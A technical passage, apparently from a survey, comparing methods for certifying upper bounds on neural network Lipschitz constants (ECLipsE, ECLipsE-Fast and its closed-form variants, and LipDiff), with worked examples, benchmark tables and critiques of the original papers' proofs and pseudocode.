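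For the toy network, solving the program at the only hidden layer gives λ_1 = 1/4 and λ_2 = 1, so M_2 = diag(1/4, 1). The corresponding ellipse has semi-axes 2 and 1, so it is exactly the image of the unit disc under W_1. The largest value of the output map (1 2) on this ellipse is √8, so c = 1/8 and the bound is √8 ≈ 2.83.

For any network with one hidden layer, including the toy network, the first program already contains the output matrix, so it is the same problem as LipSDP-Neuron. The greedy choice can make the bound looser than LipSDP-Neuron's only when there are at least two hidden layers.

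### How the greedy choice loses tightness

The program at layer k contains W_{k+1} but none of the matrices after it. A second small network shows what can go wrong. Let φ be ReLU and

f(x) = φ(φ(x)) − φ(φ(x − 1)).

The function rises from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 and is constant elsewhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The outer ReLUs don't change the function, but they add a second hidden layer that is simple enough to work out by hand. The weight matrices are W_1 = (1 1)ᵀ, W_2 = I and W_3 = (1 −1).

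The two neurons in each layer play symmetric roles, so they can share a multiplier: λ in the first layer and μ in the second. After the first layer, the ellipse has squared semi-axes

- 1/(2λ(1 − λ)) in the direction (1, 1), where both neurons change together,
- 1/(2λ) in the direction (1, −1), where they change in opposite ways.

Since W_2 is the identity, the first program minimizes the longer semi-axis, which gives λ = 1/2. The squared semi-axes are then 2 and 1. But the network's output is the difference between the two neurons, so the extent in the direction (1, −1) matters more. λ is already fixed when W_3 enters the calculation, so the best remaining choice is μ = 1, which gives γ = 2.

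Optimizing both layers jointly gives λ = 2/3 and μ = 8/9. The squared semi-axes after the first layer become 2.25 and 0.75, so the ellipse is longer but narrower. The result is γ = 27/16.

| Method | λ | μ | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | – | – | 2 |
| ECLipsE | 1/2 | 1 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2/3 | 8/9 | ≈ 1.30 |
| Exact constant | – | – | 1 |

ECLipsE's bound is 9% higher than LipSDP-Neuron's here. LipSDP-Layer gives the same bound as LipSDP-Neuron, 1.30, because the optimal multipliers are equal within each layer. So ECLipsE can be looser than LipSDP-Layer, even though ECLipsE allows more choices of multipliers.

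Both first-layer neurons have the same weight vector, and the loss occurs because making the ellipse narrower in one direction makes it longer in another. In the toy network, the weight vectors are orthogonal, and λ_1 = 1/4 and λ_2 = 1 are best in every direction, so they would still be a good choice if more layers were added after it.

### Results on random networks

Xu and Sivaranjani tested ECLipsE on 40 random ReLU networks, with 2 to 100 layers and 20 to 100 neurons per layer. Each network had 4 inputs and 1 output. They drew the weights from a normal distribution and rescaled each matrix to a norm between 0.4 and 1.8. All methods in the table below ran on a 12-core laptop, with a limit of 15 minutes per network.

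The table shows the results for 80 neurons per layer. It gives each bound as a fraction of the product bound, with the computation time in brackets.

| Layers | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.765 (28 s) | 0.765 (303 s) | 0.878 (125 s) |
| 30 | 0.738 (43 s) | over 15 min | 0.861 (393 s) |
| 50 | 0.670 (82 s) | – | over 15 min |
| 75 | 0.627 (120 s) | – | – |
| 100 | 0.557 (157 s) | – | – |

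ECLipsE finished on all 40 networks, and the largest took 189 seconds. On a network with 20 layers of 100 neurons each, it took 36 seconds, compared with 789 for LipSDP-Neuron.

The greedy choice loosened the bounds only slightly. Xu and Sivaranjani list bounds from both ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron for 26 networks. For the five networks with one hidden layer, the bounds agree to all printed digits, as the theory predicts. The gap was largest for narrow, deep networks. With 20 neurons per layer, the ECLipsE bound was 0.2% higher at 5 layers, 0.7% higher at 50 and about 1% higher at 75. With 100 neurons per layer, the gap stayed below 0.2% up to 20 layers, the greatest depth at that width for which both bounds are listed.

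These figures measure the distance to another upper bound, not to the true Lipschitz constant. Random weights may also favour a greedy method. In the two-neuron example, the output matrix singles out a direction that the previous matrix does not. Independent random layers have no such systematic pattern, but trained layers might.

The appendix also lists bounds from CPLip, which are much lower than all the others. They are about half the LipSDP-Layer bound for every network on which CPLip finished, whatever its depth or width. A ratio this constant looks more like a scaling error than a better method, so these values are only weak evidence that ECLipsE's bounds are loose. LipDiff, a first-order method that Xu and Sivaranjani ran on two GPUs, gave values above the product bound in every result they list.

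### Comparison with cutting the network

For deep networks, a fairer comparison is with LipSDP applied to pieces of the network, since splitting also makes the computation grow only linearly with depth. Xu and Sivaranjani compared the two approaches on 100-layer networks with 80 to 160 neurons per layer, using split settings of 3, 5 and 10. They plotted the results but did not list the numbers for LipSDP. According to their slides, ECLipsE gave the tightest bound in every case and was faster than LipSDP-Neuron at every split setting. In the earlier tests, ECLipsE's bounds were 0.557 and 0.606 times the product bound for the networks with 80 and 100 neurons per layer.

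They do list numbers for 50-layer networks with wider layers, using a 30-minute time limit. The bounds are again fractions of the product bound.

| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE | LipSDP-Neuron, split by 5 | LipSDP-Layer, split by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.744 (388 s) | 0.758 (451 s) | 0.873 (93 s) |
| 200 | 0.773 (1,387 s) | 0.785 (1,378 s) | 0.888 (210 s) |
| 300 | over 30 min | over 30 min | 0.899 (612 s) |

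The paper describes the split setting both as the size of the pieces and as their number. The running times suggest that it is the size, with five layers per piece. Judging by the earlier tests, LipSDP-Neuron would have needed about 445 seconds for five pieces of ten layers with only 100 neurons per layer, so 451 seconds with 150 neurons per layer would be surprisingly fast.

In this table, ECLipsE's bounds are only about 2% lower than those from the split version of LipSDP-Neuron, and the times are similar. If each piece had five layers, there were nine cuts, and together they raised the bound by only about 2% relative to ECLipsE's, much less than the 10% per cut in the earlier hypothetical example. The pieces can also be solved in parallel, whereas ECLipsE has to work through the layers in order.

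Using one multiplier per neuron made a larger difference than how the network was divided. The split LipSDP-Layer bounds are 15 to 17% higher than ECLipsE's but took much less time to compute.

### Trained MNIST classifiers

The only trained networks in the experiments are four MNIST classifiers with 784 inputs, two hidden layers and 10 outputs. Their hidden layers have 100, 200, 300 or 400 neurons, and all four reach at least 97% accuracy. Xu and Sivaranjani report that ECLipsE was considerably faster than LipSDP-Neuron and gave very similar bounds. For networks this shallow, they recommend ECLipsE-Fast, which replaces the small semidefinite programs with a formula.

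ECLipsE saves time here even though there are few layers to separate, partly because of the number of inputs. LipSDP's matrix includes a row for every input, bringing the total to 994 rows for the network with 100 neurons per hidden layer. In ECLipsE, the inputs enter only through W_1 W_1ᵀ, which has 100 rows, so both of its programs have 200 rows.

These networks provide little evidence about how well the greedy choice works in deep trained networks. They have only two hidden layers, so ECLipsE makes just one choice without the output matrix, at the first layer.

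### The cost of wide layers

Each of the n programs has about 2m rows and m unknowns, so the standard estimate is O(nm⁴) operations in total, compared with O(n⁴m⁴) for LipSDP. Doubling the depth doubles the work, but doubling the width still multiplies it by up to 16.

In the measurements, computation time grew roughly linearly with width only for narrow layers, although Xu and Sivaranjani's slides describe it as growing linearly with both width and depth. With 50 layers, the time rose from 17 seconds at 20 neurons per layer to 102 seconds at 100, then to 1,387 seconds at 200, almost 14 times as long. The growth for narrow layers is probably close to linear because the fixed time for setting up each program dominates when the programs are small.

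If running time grows with the fourth power of layer width, the 200-neuron result implies about two hours for 50 layers of 300 neurons and about ten days for 50 layers of 1,000. Splitting the network further by depth would not help, because each program already covers a single layer. Most of the remaining computation is spent optimizing m separate multipliers with a semidefinite solver.

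## Closed-form bounds without a solver: ECLipsE-Fast and its refinements

ECLipsE-Fast, the second algorithm in Xu and Sivaranjani's NeurIPS paper, replaces ECLipsE's small semidefinite programs with a formula. It uses one multiplier per layer and needs only standard matrix computations, so it can handle much wider layers. On a laptop, it took 15.6 seconds to bound the Lipschitz constant of a random network with 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, although the result was only 9% below the product bound.

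In 2025, Syed and Hu showed that this formula belongs to a large family of closed-form rules, all of which give valid bounds. They proposed four such rules. The best of them gave bounds 3 to 8% tighter than ECLipsE-Fast on MNIST networks and up to 9% tighter on random ones, but no single rule was best in every case.

### The formula for each layer

With one multiplier λ for the whole layer, the recursion becomes

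M_{k+1} = 2λI − λ² F_k, where F_k = W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ.

Let σ_k be the largest eigenvalue of F_k. Each eigenvalue μ of F_k produces an eigenvalue 2λ − λ²μ of M_{k+1}, and the smallest of these is 2λ − λ²σ_k. It is positive for λ between 0 and 2/σ_k, and it is largest in the middle of that range. ECLipsE-Fast chooses this middle value:

λ_k = 1/σ_k = 1/σ_max(W_k M_k⁻¹ W_kᵀ).

The algorithm starts with M_1 = I and alternates between computing λ_k and M_{k+1}. After the last hidden layer, √σ_{l+1} is the Lipschitz bound. Xu and Sivaranjani write the formula with a 2 in the numerator because their multipliers are twice as large.

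In the ellipsoid picture, this λ_k minimizes the length of the longest semi-axis of layer k's ellipsoid. Unlike ECLipsE's program, the formula doesn't use the next weight matrix.

For the toy network, F_1 = diag(4, 1), so σ_1 = 4 and λ_1 = 1/4. This gives M_2 = diag(1/4, 7/16), so the ellipse has semi-axes 2 and 1.51, compared with 2 and 1 for ECLipsE. The final value is γ = 4 + 64/7 ≈ 13.14, and the bound is 3.63.

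### Why the bound never exceeds the product bound

The proof that ECLipsE is never worse than the product bound relied on this same multiplier, so it applies here too. The smallest eigenvalue of M_{k+1} is 2/σ_k − 1/σ_k = 1/σ_k, so

M_{k+1} ⪰ I/σ_k = λ_k I.

It follows that

σ_{k+1} ≤ σ_k · σ_max(W_{k+1})².

Since σ_1 = σ_max(W_1)², σ_{l+1} is at most the square of the product bound.

The proof in Xu and Sivaranjani's appendix uses M_{k+1} = I/σ_k, but equality holds only if all the eigenvalues of F_k are equal. Syed and Hu give the correct inequality. If equality held at every layer, the recursion would reproduce the product bound.

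The improvement over the product bound comes from the other eigenvalues of F_k. In a direction where F_k has eigenvalue 0, M_{k+1} has eigenvalue 2/σ_k, twice the minimum. M_{k+1} is never larger than 2I/σ_k, so each hidden layer can lower the squared bound by at most a factor of 2, and the bound itself by at most a factor of √2.

Some networks need a much larger reduction. For Scaman and Virmaux's 10-layer network, the product bound of 19,248 was more than 1,000 times the grid-search value. Even with ten hidden layers, ECLipsE-Fast can lower the product bound by a factor of at most 32, so its bound for this network could not be below about 600.

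### Cost and results on wide networks

For n hidden layers of m neurons, ECLipsE-Fast takes O(nm³) operations, compared with O(nm⁴) for ECLipsE. The m³ comes from multiplying and factoring m-by-m matrices. The method processes one layer at a time, so its working memory does not grow with depth.

*Power iteration* is a standard way to find σ_k. It repeatedly multiplies a vector by F_k and rescales it, so the vector gradually turns towards the leading eigenvector. Syed and Hu note that this does not require the inverse of M_k. To compute F_k v, one multiplies v by W_kᵀ, solves a linear system with M_k and multiplies the solution by W_k.

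Power iteration approaches σ_k from below, which is harmless inside the recursion because a slightly low estimate only makes λ_k slightly too large, and any value below 2/σ_k is allowed. At the last step, however, σ_{l+1} is the squared bound itself, so a low estimate would make the bound invalid, and a proof needs an upper estimate instead. Repeatedly squaring the matrix gives one. For a symmetric matrix A with no negative eigenvalues, the p-th root of the Frobenius norm of Aᵖ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is never below the largest eigenvalue and converges to it as p grows. The computation must still control rounding error.

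Xu and Sivaranjani tested ECLipsE-Fast on random networks with 50 layers. The table gives its bounds as fractions of the product bound, with computation times in brackets, and compares them with bounds from LipSDP-Layer, which ran on the split network with a 30-minute limit.

| Neurons per layer | ECLipsE-Fast | LipSDP-Layer, split by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.868 (0.4 s) | 0.873 (93 s) |
| 200 | 0.884 (0.6 s) | 0.888 (210 s) |
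| 300 | 0.897 (1.3 s) | 0.899 (612 s) |
| 400 | 0.900 (2.7 s) | over 30 min |
| 500 | 0.904 (3.7 s) | – |
| 1,000 | 0.912 (15.6 s) | – |

The network with 1,000 neurons per layer has 49,000 hidden neurons. Its LipSDP matrix would take up about 19 GB in double precision, more than the laptop's 16 GB of memory.

ECLipsE-Fast is slightly tighter than LipSDP-Layer in this table because splitting the network loosened the LipSDP-Layer bound. On smaller random networks, where Xu and Sivaranjani could run LipSDP-Layer without splitting, the ECLipsE-Fast bound was less than 1% higher. For 30 layers of 80 neurons, LipSDP-Layer took 393 seconds and ECLipsE-Fast took 0.06 seconds.

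Most of the lost tightness therefore comes from using one multiplier per layer. At 200 neurons per layer, ECLipsE, which uses a separate multiplier for each neuron, reached 0.773, so ECLipsE-Fast achieved only about half of ECLipsE's reduction. This loss cannot be measured at 1,000 neurons because results for ECLipsE and LipSDP-Neuron are missing at greater widths.

### Any multipliers that pass a simple test

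Syed and Hu asked which other multipliers could be used in the recursion. The only requirement is that every M_{k+1} = 2Λ_k − Λ_k F_k Λ_k is positive definite. Multiplying by Λ_k⁻¹ on both sides turns this into

Λ_k⁻¹ ≻ ½ F_k.

So any diagonal matrix that exceeds half of F_k by a positive definite matrix provides valid multipliers. The problem at each layer is to find such a matrix without a solver. Syed and Hu give four rules for doing this, all with an adjustable scale c. Three of the rules allow a different multiplier for each neuron.

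The scaled spectral norm rule, ECLipsE-SN, uses

Λ_k = (c/σ_k) · I, with 0 < c < 2.

ECLipsE-Fast is the case c = 1. If c may differ from layer to layer, this rule covers every λ that keeps M_{k+1} positive definite, so the lowest bound it can give is the LipSDP-Layer bound.

ECLipsE-GC replaces the largest eigenvalue with row sums. By the Gershgorin circle theorem, a symmetric matrix has no negative eigenvalue if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Let r_i = Σ_j |F_k(i, j)|, including the diagonal entry. The matrix diag(r) − F_k meets this condition, so diag(r) ⪰ F_k. The rule is then

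Λ_k(i, i) = c/r_i, with 0 < c < 2.

If a row of F_k is zero, any positive multiplier works. Neurons with small row sums get larger multipliers, which isn't possible when every neuron in a layer shares one multiplier.

ECLipsE-GCS weights the entries before adding them up. For any positive numbers q_i, the scaled row sums

r_i = (1/q_i) Σ_j q_j |F_k(i, j)|

also satisfy diag(r) ⪰ F_k, because Q⁻¹F_kQ has the same eigenvalues as F_k, where Q = diag(q). Syed and Hu set q_i to the diagonal entry F_k(i, i). If F_k has only positive entries and q is its leading eigenvector, every r_i equals σ_k and the rule with c = 1 is the same as ECLipsE-Fast.

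The last rule, ECLipsE-Shift, first subtracts a diagonal matrix T_k from both sides of the test. It then needs a single number that is larger than the remainder:

1/Λ_k(i, i) = T_k(i, i) + c · σ_max(½F_k − T_k), with c > 1.

Syed and Hu take T_k to be the diagonal of ½F_k. This treats each neuron's own contribution separately and leaves only the couplings between different neurons in the remainder.

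### What the scale c changes

For ECLipsE-SN, the smallest eigenvalue of M_{k+1} is c(2 − c)/σ_k. It reaches its maximum, 1/σ_k, only at c = 1, and the comparison with the product bound relies on this value. For any other c, each hidden layer could increase the squared bound by a factor of up to 1/(c(2 − c)). At c = 1.3, the bound itself could grow by up to 4.8% per layer relative to the product bound, or by a factor of about 107 over 99 hidden layers in the worst case.

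A larger c can still give a tighter bound. Raising c from 1 to 1.3 increases the eigenvalues of M_{k+1} in every direction where the eigenvalue of F_k is below 87% of σ_k and decreases them in the others. Whether this helps depends on which directions the following layers amplify. ECLipsE-Fast's choice is the safest without that information, but not generally the best. Syed and Hu point out that even the last multiplier should depend on the output matrix.

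The guarantee also fails for row sums, even with c = 1. Take a network where W_1 has rows (3 0) and (1 1), and W_2 = (1 0). The output does not depend on the second neuron, so the Lipschitz constant is 3. The product bound is 3.18 and ECLipsE-Fast gives 3.09. The coupling to the unused neuron increases the first row sum, so ECLipsE-GC gives 3.22, which is valid but worse than the product bound.

### The rules on two small networks

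The table shows the results of applying the rules to the toy network and to f(x) = φ(φ(x)) − φ(φ(x − 1)), the function with two hidden layers from the discussion of ECLipsE's greedy choice. For ECLipsE-SN, both layers use the same c, set to the best shared value.

| Method | Toy network | Two hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 4.47 | 2 |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 3.63 | 1.63 |
| ECLipsE-SN, best shared c | 3.42 (c ≈ 1.37) | 1.47 (c ≈ 1.4) |
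| ECLipsE-GC, c = 1 | 2.83 | 1.63 |
| LipSDP-Layer | 3.42 | 1.30 |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 2.83 | 1.30 |
| Exact constant | 2.83 | 1 |

ECLipsE-GC gives the exact value on the toy network only because F_1 = W_1W_1ᵀ is diagonal. The row sums are then the diagonal entries, 4 and 1, so the multipliers are 1/4 and 1, the optimal values found earlier. In the second network, both neurons in a layer have the same row sum, σ_k, so ECLipsE-GC gives the same result as ECLipsE-Fast.

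The bound for the toy network also depends strongly on c. With c = 1.99, a value Syed and Hu use on MNIST networks, ECLipsE-GC would give about 20 instead of 2.83.

ECLipsE-Shift fails on the toy network. Subtracting the diagonal leaves zero, so the formula gives Λ_1⁻¹ = ½F_1, which violates the strict inequality and makes M_2 zero. Adding a fixed positive margin s to each 1/Λ_1(i, i) fixes this. The squared bound is then 2.5/s + 4 + 2.5s, which is smallest at s = 1, where the bound is 3.

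In the second network, sharing one scale across layers loosens the bound from 1.30 to 1.47. LipSDP-Layer can use a different scale in each layer, which corresponds to c = 4/3 in the first layer and c approaching 2 in the second.

### Results on trained MNIST networks

Syed and Hu ran the rules on the four MNIST networks with two hidden layers from Xu and Sivaranjani's experiments. The table gives the scale c for each rule and the bounds for hidden layers of 100 to 400 neurons.

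| Rule | c | 100 neurons | 200 neurons | 300 neurons | 400 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECLipsE-Fast | 1 | 18.79 | 19.66 | 19.50 | 19.92 |
| SN | 1.3 | 17.40 | 19.29 | 18.75 | 19.04 |
| GC | 1.99 | 18.23 | 20.58 | 20.82 | 21.38 |
| GCS | 1.99 | 17.71 | 19.28 | 19.20 | 19.92 |
| Shift | 1.7 | 17.32 | 19.04 | 18.44 | 18.92 |

Shift gave the tightest bound on all four networks, 3 to 8% below ECLipsE-Fast's. Changing c from 1 to 1.3 in SN lowered the bound by 2 to 7%, so much of this improvement doesn't require separate multipliers. GC gave a tighter bound than ECLipsE-Fast only for the narrowest network, and its bound was 7% worse for the widest.

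Every SN bound comes from a feasible point of LipSDP-Layer, so the optimal LipSDP-Layer bound for the network with 100 neurons per layer is at most 17.40. The ECLipsE-Fast bound is at least 8% above that optimum. On random networks the gap was 1% or less, so that close agreement doesn't carry over to this trained network, even though it has only two hidden layers.

### Results on random networks

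For random networks, Syed and Hu used Xu and Sivaranjani's published code. Their ECLipsE-Fast values for networks with 100 neurons per layer match the earlier ones to all printed digits, so the two papers' results can be compared directly, and the table combines them. Syed and Hu set c to 1 for SN, GC and GCS and to 2 for Shift, so SN is the same as ECLipsE-Fast.

| Layers | Product bound | ECLipsE-Fast | GC | GCS | Shift | ECLipsE |
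|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| 30 | 2.52 | 2.20 | 2.11 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
| 50 | 46.47 | 39.53 | 37.43 | 44.50 | 39.48 | 33.26 |
| 75 | 6.93 | 5.63 | 5.21 | 6.62 | 5.62 | 4.52 |
| 100 | 95.26 | 74.57 | 67.64 | 91.33 | 74.40 | 57.73 |

Here GC is the best closed-form rule, and its advantage over ECLipsE-Fast grows with depth, from about 4% at 30 layers to 9% at 100. At 30 layers, its bound is also below the LipSDP-Layer bound of 2.197, which took 688 seconds to compute. So separate multipliers from a simple formula can give a tighter bound than one optimized multiplier per layer. Shift barely improves on ECLipsE-Fast. At 100 layers, the GCS bound is 22% worse than that of ECLipsE-Fast and only slightly below the product bound.

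Syed and Hu found the same pattern when they fixed the depth at 100 layers and varied the width. With 120 neurons per layer, ECLipsE-Fast gave a bound of 15.30, GC gave 14.01 and GCS gave 18.35. With 140 neurons, the bounds were 27.84, 25.72 and 32.64 respectively. Raising c to 1.3 for SN, which had helped on the MNIST networks, made the bounds worse.

GC's success probably depends on how the code generates weights. Xu and Sivaranjani describe the weights as normally distributed but don't give the mean, and their results suggest it isn't zero. In their network with 4 inputs, one hidden layer of 100 neurons and one output, F_1 has rank at most 4, so M_2⁻¹ equals σ_1/2 in at least 96 directions and is at most σ_1 in the others. Independent output weights with mean zero would have only about 4% of their squared length in those few other directions, so ECLipsE-Fast should give about 0.72 times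 the product bound, but the reported ratio is 0.93. Weights that mostly have the same sign would explain this, because the output weights would then point in nearly the same direction as the strongest output of the first layer.

With such weights, the entries of F_k are mostly positive too, so adding their absolute values loses little. With independent zero-mean weights, a typical row sum for a square layer of 100 neurons would be about twice the largest eigenvalue, because absolute values prevent positive and negative entries from cancelling. Syed and Hu's choices of c fit this pattern. On the trained MNIST networks, whose weights presumably have both signs, they used c = 1.99 for GC, which nearly halves the effect of the row sums.

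Same-sign weights would also explain the order of the GC, ECLipsE-Fast and GCS bounds. Suppose F_k(i, j) is close to a_i a_j, where the positive numbers a_i measure how strongly each neuron responds. The row sums in GC are then proportional to a_i, so weakly responding neurons get large multipliers. ECLipsE-Fast gives all neurons the same multiplier. In GCS, with q_i = a_i², the scaled row sums are proportional to 1/a_i, so weakly responding neurons get small multipliers. This reverses the order of the multipliers in GC and makes the bound much looser on these networks.

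### Choosing a rule

Since all the results are valid, one can compute several and keep the smallest. Syed and Hu recommend using the same c in every layer, searching over its value for each rule, and reporting the smallest bound. If ECLipsE-Fast is among the candidates, the result can't exceed the product bound.

This takes little compute for most networks. Xu and Sivaranjani's code took 0.19 seconds to run ECLipsE-Fast on 100 layers of 100 neurons. At that speed, trying four rules with 20 values of c each would take about 15 seconds, while ECLipsE needed 189 seconds for a single bound. For 50 layers of 1,000 neurons, the same search would take about 20 minutes. GC and GCS were also faster than ECLipsE-Fast in Syed and Hu's measurements because summing rows takes less computation than finding the largest eigenvalue.

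Different layers of a network can use different rules, because the test Λ_k⁻¹ ≻ ½F_k applies to each layer separately. Rules can also be combined within a layer, since any weighted average of two valid choices of Λ_k⁻¹ is also valid. Syed and Hu mention such averages but don't test them.

Later experiments confirm that the best rule depends on the network. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) used the four rules to bound how strongly disturbances affect a feedback loop that contains a neural network. In their basic test, a tighter Lipschitz bound gives a smaller bound on this effect. For a network with 5,000 layers of 50 neurons, GC and GCS gave the smallest value, 7.61, compared with 9.53 for Shift and 10.61 for SN, while ECLipsE did not finish within an hour. For a trained tanh network that corrects a spacecraft's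 docking controller, ECLipsE gave 1.96, Shift was the best closed-form rule at 2.01, and GC and GCS gave 2.08.

This 2026 paper still lists ECLipsE-Fast and Syed and Hu's four variants as the available closed-form methods. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) adds a formula for bounded input regions. The formula adjusts the slope intervals and can make the bound looser.

Even the best closed-form bound can be well above the bound obtained by optimizing separate multipliers. On the 100-layer random network, GC's bound is 17% higher than ECLipsE's and closes only about 40% of the gap between ECLipsE-Fast and ECLipsE.

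## First-order eigenvalue optimization for image-scale networks: LipDiff

LipDiff searches for the best multipliers, a step the closed-form rules skip to save time. It uses gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, instead of a semidefinite solver. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs* to get around the memory limits of interior-point solvers. LipDiff optimizes the multipliers of all layers together, so it avoids ECLipsE's greedy choices.

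For a CIFAR-10 image classifier with 1.3 million parameters, LipDiff took 46 minutes to compute a bound 58% below the product bound. Wang and colleagues also applied it to parts of AlexNet, but one of those results relies on an estimated eigenvalue, so it is not a proven bound. On deep random networks, Xu and Sivaranjani obtained values up to 2.6 million times the product bound.

### Replacing the matrix constraint with a penalty

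An interior-point solver works with dense matrices and solves a large system of linear equations at every step. Gradient descent needs only the objective's gradient, but it cannot easily keep a matrix free of positive eigenvalues. LipDiff therefore moves the matrix constraint into the objective.

Take a network with one hidden layer and one output. Let v be the row of output weights and w_i the weight vector of neuron i, with squared length a_i. An input change Δx of length at most 1 causes changes Δz in the outputs of the hidden neurons. LipDiff uses the matrix

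```
    ⎡ κ + Σ a_i μ_i − ζ       0            v        ⎤
C = ⎢         0              −κI         W_1ᵀ Λ     ⎥
    ⎣         vᵀ             Λ W_1   −2Λ − diag(μ)  ⎦
```

The unknowns are ζ, κ, the multipliers in Λ and one extra number μ_i per neuron, all nonnegative. For the stacked vector u = (1, Δx, Δz), multiplying out gives

uᵀCu = 2vΔz − ζ + κ(1 − ‖Δx‖²) + 2Δzᵀ Λ(W_1Δx − Δz) + Σ μ_i(a_i − Δz_i²).

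The last three terms are nonnegative for every change the network can produce. The input change has length at most 1, the slope inequality covers the term with Λ, and no neuron's output can change by more than the length of its weight vector. Therefore

2vΔz ≤ ζ + uᵀCu.

If C has no positive eigenvalue, uᵀCu is at most 0 and ζ/2 is a Lipschitz bound. Minimizing ζ under this constraint is equivalent to solving LipSDP.

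If C does have a positive eigenvalue, uᵀCu may be positive, but it is at most e·‖u‖², where e is the largest eigenvalue of C, or 0 if that is negative. The length of u is also limited:

‖u‖² = 1 + ‖Δx‖² + ‖Δz‖² ≤ 2 + Σ a_i.

Call the right side ρ. Then the quantity

J = ζ + ρ·e

is at least 2vΔz for every possible change, so J/2 is a Lipschitz bound whether or not C satisfies the constraint. LipDiff minimizes J, and the only remaining constraints are that the unknowns stay nonnegative.

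The number ρ also bounds the trace of X, the unknown matrix in the dual of the semidefinite program. X stands in for uuᵀ, whose trace is ‖u‖², like the order-one moment matrix in the Shor relaxation. Adding the constraint that the trace of X is at most ρ excludes no feasible X and leaves the optimum unchanged. In the original program, this constraint appears as the penalty ρ·e. Wang and colleagues prove that the smallest value of J/2 equals the LipSDP-Neuron bound. With a smaller penalty factor, violating the semidefinite constraint might reduce the rest of J by more than the penalty adds.

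Their proof also shows how to turn any choice of unknowns into a feasible point. Raising κ and every μ_i by e, and ζ by ρe, subtracts e from every diagonal entry of C and leaves the other entries unchanged. The new matrix has no positive eigenvalue, and the new ζ equals the old J.

For deeper networks, C has one block per layer and ρ has one term per hidden neuron. The term for a neuron in layer k is the squared length of its weight vector times σ_max(W_1)² ⋯ σ_max(W_{k−1})². For networks with several outputs, a similar program bounds the square of the Lipschitz constant.

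### When an iterate gives a valid bound

For the toy network, a_1 = 4 and a_2 = 1, so ρ = 7. At the optimum, ζ = 2√8 ≈ 5.66, which gives the exact bound of 2.83. The other unknowns are κ = √8, μ = 0, and multipliers of 0.71 and 2.83, which are the earlier values, 1/4 and 1, multiplied by the bound.

Suppose gradient descent overshoots and lowers ζ to 5. Then ζ/2 is 2.5, which is below the true constant. But the largest eigenvalue of C is now about 0.175, so J is about 6.22 and the bound is 3.11, which is loose but valid.

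Apart from rounding error, every iterate gives a valid bound in this way under three conditions:

- The unknowns must be nonnegative. Gradient descent can push them below zero, so the program has to reset negative values after each step. Wang and colleagues describe this projection in the text, but their pseudocode omits it.
- The value of e must not be below the true largest eigenvalue. In the toy example, an estimate of 0.08 instead of 0.175 would give a "bound" of 2.78, which is too low.
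- The value of ρ must not be too small. For a deep network, it depends on the largest singular values of the weight matrices, so a proof needs upper estimates of these too.

General-purpose first-order solvers offer no such guarantee if a user stops them early. Wang and colleagues ran the solver SCS on an MNIST network with two hidden layers and got 7.38, while MOSEK returned 7.43. They could not tell whether the lower value was valid. With only 50 iterations, SCS could return zero or infinity.

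### Gradients from the leading eigenvector

Let u now be a unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue of C. If that eigenvalue is positive, u is the direction in which C violates the constraint most. The derivative of the eigenvalue with respect to the multiplier of neuron i is

2u_{z,i}(w_iᵀ u_x − u_{z,i}),

where u_x and u_z are the parts of u that correspond to the inputs and the hidden neurons. This is twice the neuron's slope expression. If u describes a change that the neuron could not produce because its slope would fall outside [0, 1], the expression is negative, and raising the multiplier lowers the eigenvalue.

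When several eigenvalues share the largest value, J may not have a unique gradient, but any of the leading eigenvectors gives a subgradient that can be used instead. Subgradient methods are slow to reach high accuracy because the number of steps grows like 1/ε² for an error of ε, so a tenfold smaller error takes about 100 times as many steps. Interior-point solvers need far fewer steps, but each step takes much more time and memory. Wang and colleagues argue that an error between 0.01 and 0.1 is usually good enough for a Lipschitz bound.

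LipDiff finds the largest eigenvalue of C with the Lanczos method. Starting from a vector b, the method computes Cb, C²b and so on, and builds a small matrix that describes how C acts on the space these vectors span. The largest eigenvalue of this small matrix approximates that of C. Wang and colleagues used 15 Lanczos steps for a small MNIST network and 50 for the CIFAR-10 network.

The Lanczos method only needs products of C with vectors, so the program never has to store C. It computes each product by multiplying by the weight matrices and their transposes, or by applying the corresponding convolutions. PyTorch differentiates the whole calculation and runs it on a GPU, and the Adam optimizer updates the unknowns.

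### The product bound as a starting point

LipDiff can start from the feasible point that corresponds to the product bound P by setting κ = P, ζ = 2P and μ = 0 and using Syed and Hu's multipliers for this point, multiplied by P. The first value of J/2 is then P. If the program keeps the lowest valid value it finds, the result can't be worse than P. The published pseudocode instead returns the last value of J, which could be higher than the first.

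LipDiff depends heavily on a good starting point for convolutional networks. After 2,000 iterations from random values, its bound was 2,202 for an MNIST network and 1,732 for the CIFAR-10 network, which are 89 and 49 times the respective product bounds. Both bounds are useless, even though minimizing J exactly would give the LipSDP bound.

LipDiff can also start from any other feasible point, such as the one ECLipsE-Fast produces, but ECLipsE-Fast was not available when Wang and colleagues published LipDiff.

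### What approximate eigenvalues do to the certificate

Like power iteration, the Lanczos method approaches the largest eigenvalue from below, so the reported bound may be too low by up to ρ/2 times the error in e.

An inaccurate eigenvector does little harm during the optimization. It may give a poor step, but the program can still evaluate the final multipliers exactly. For the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, Wang and colleagues did this and reported only numbers based on exact eigenvalues.

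If the matrix is too large to compute an exact eigenvalue, the layer-by-layer recursion that checks a feasible point of LipSDP can prove a bound instead. This works because, after the shift by e, adding each neuron's Λ entry to its μ_i and dividing by a common factor gives ordinary LipSDP multipliers. The recursion's matrices may still be large, because a convolutional layer for large images can have tens of thousands of outputs.

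### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues ran LipDiff on a server with four Nvidia A100 GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory. LipSDP ran on the same server's processors, which had 528 GB. The three main networks were:

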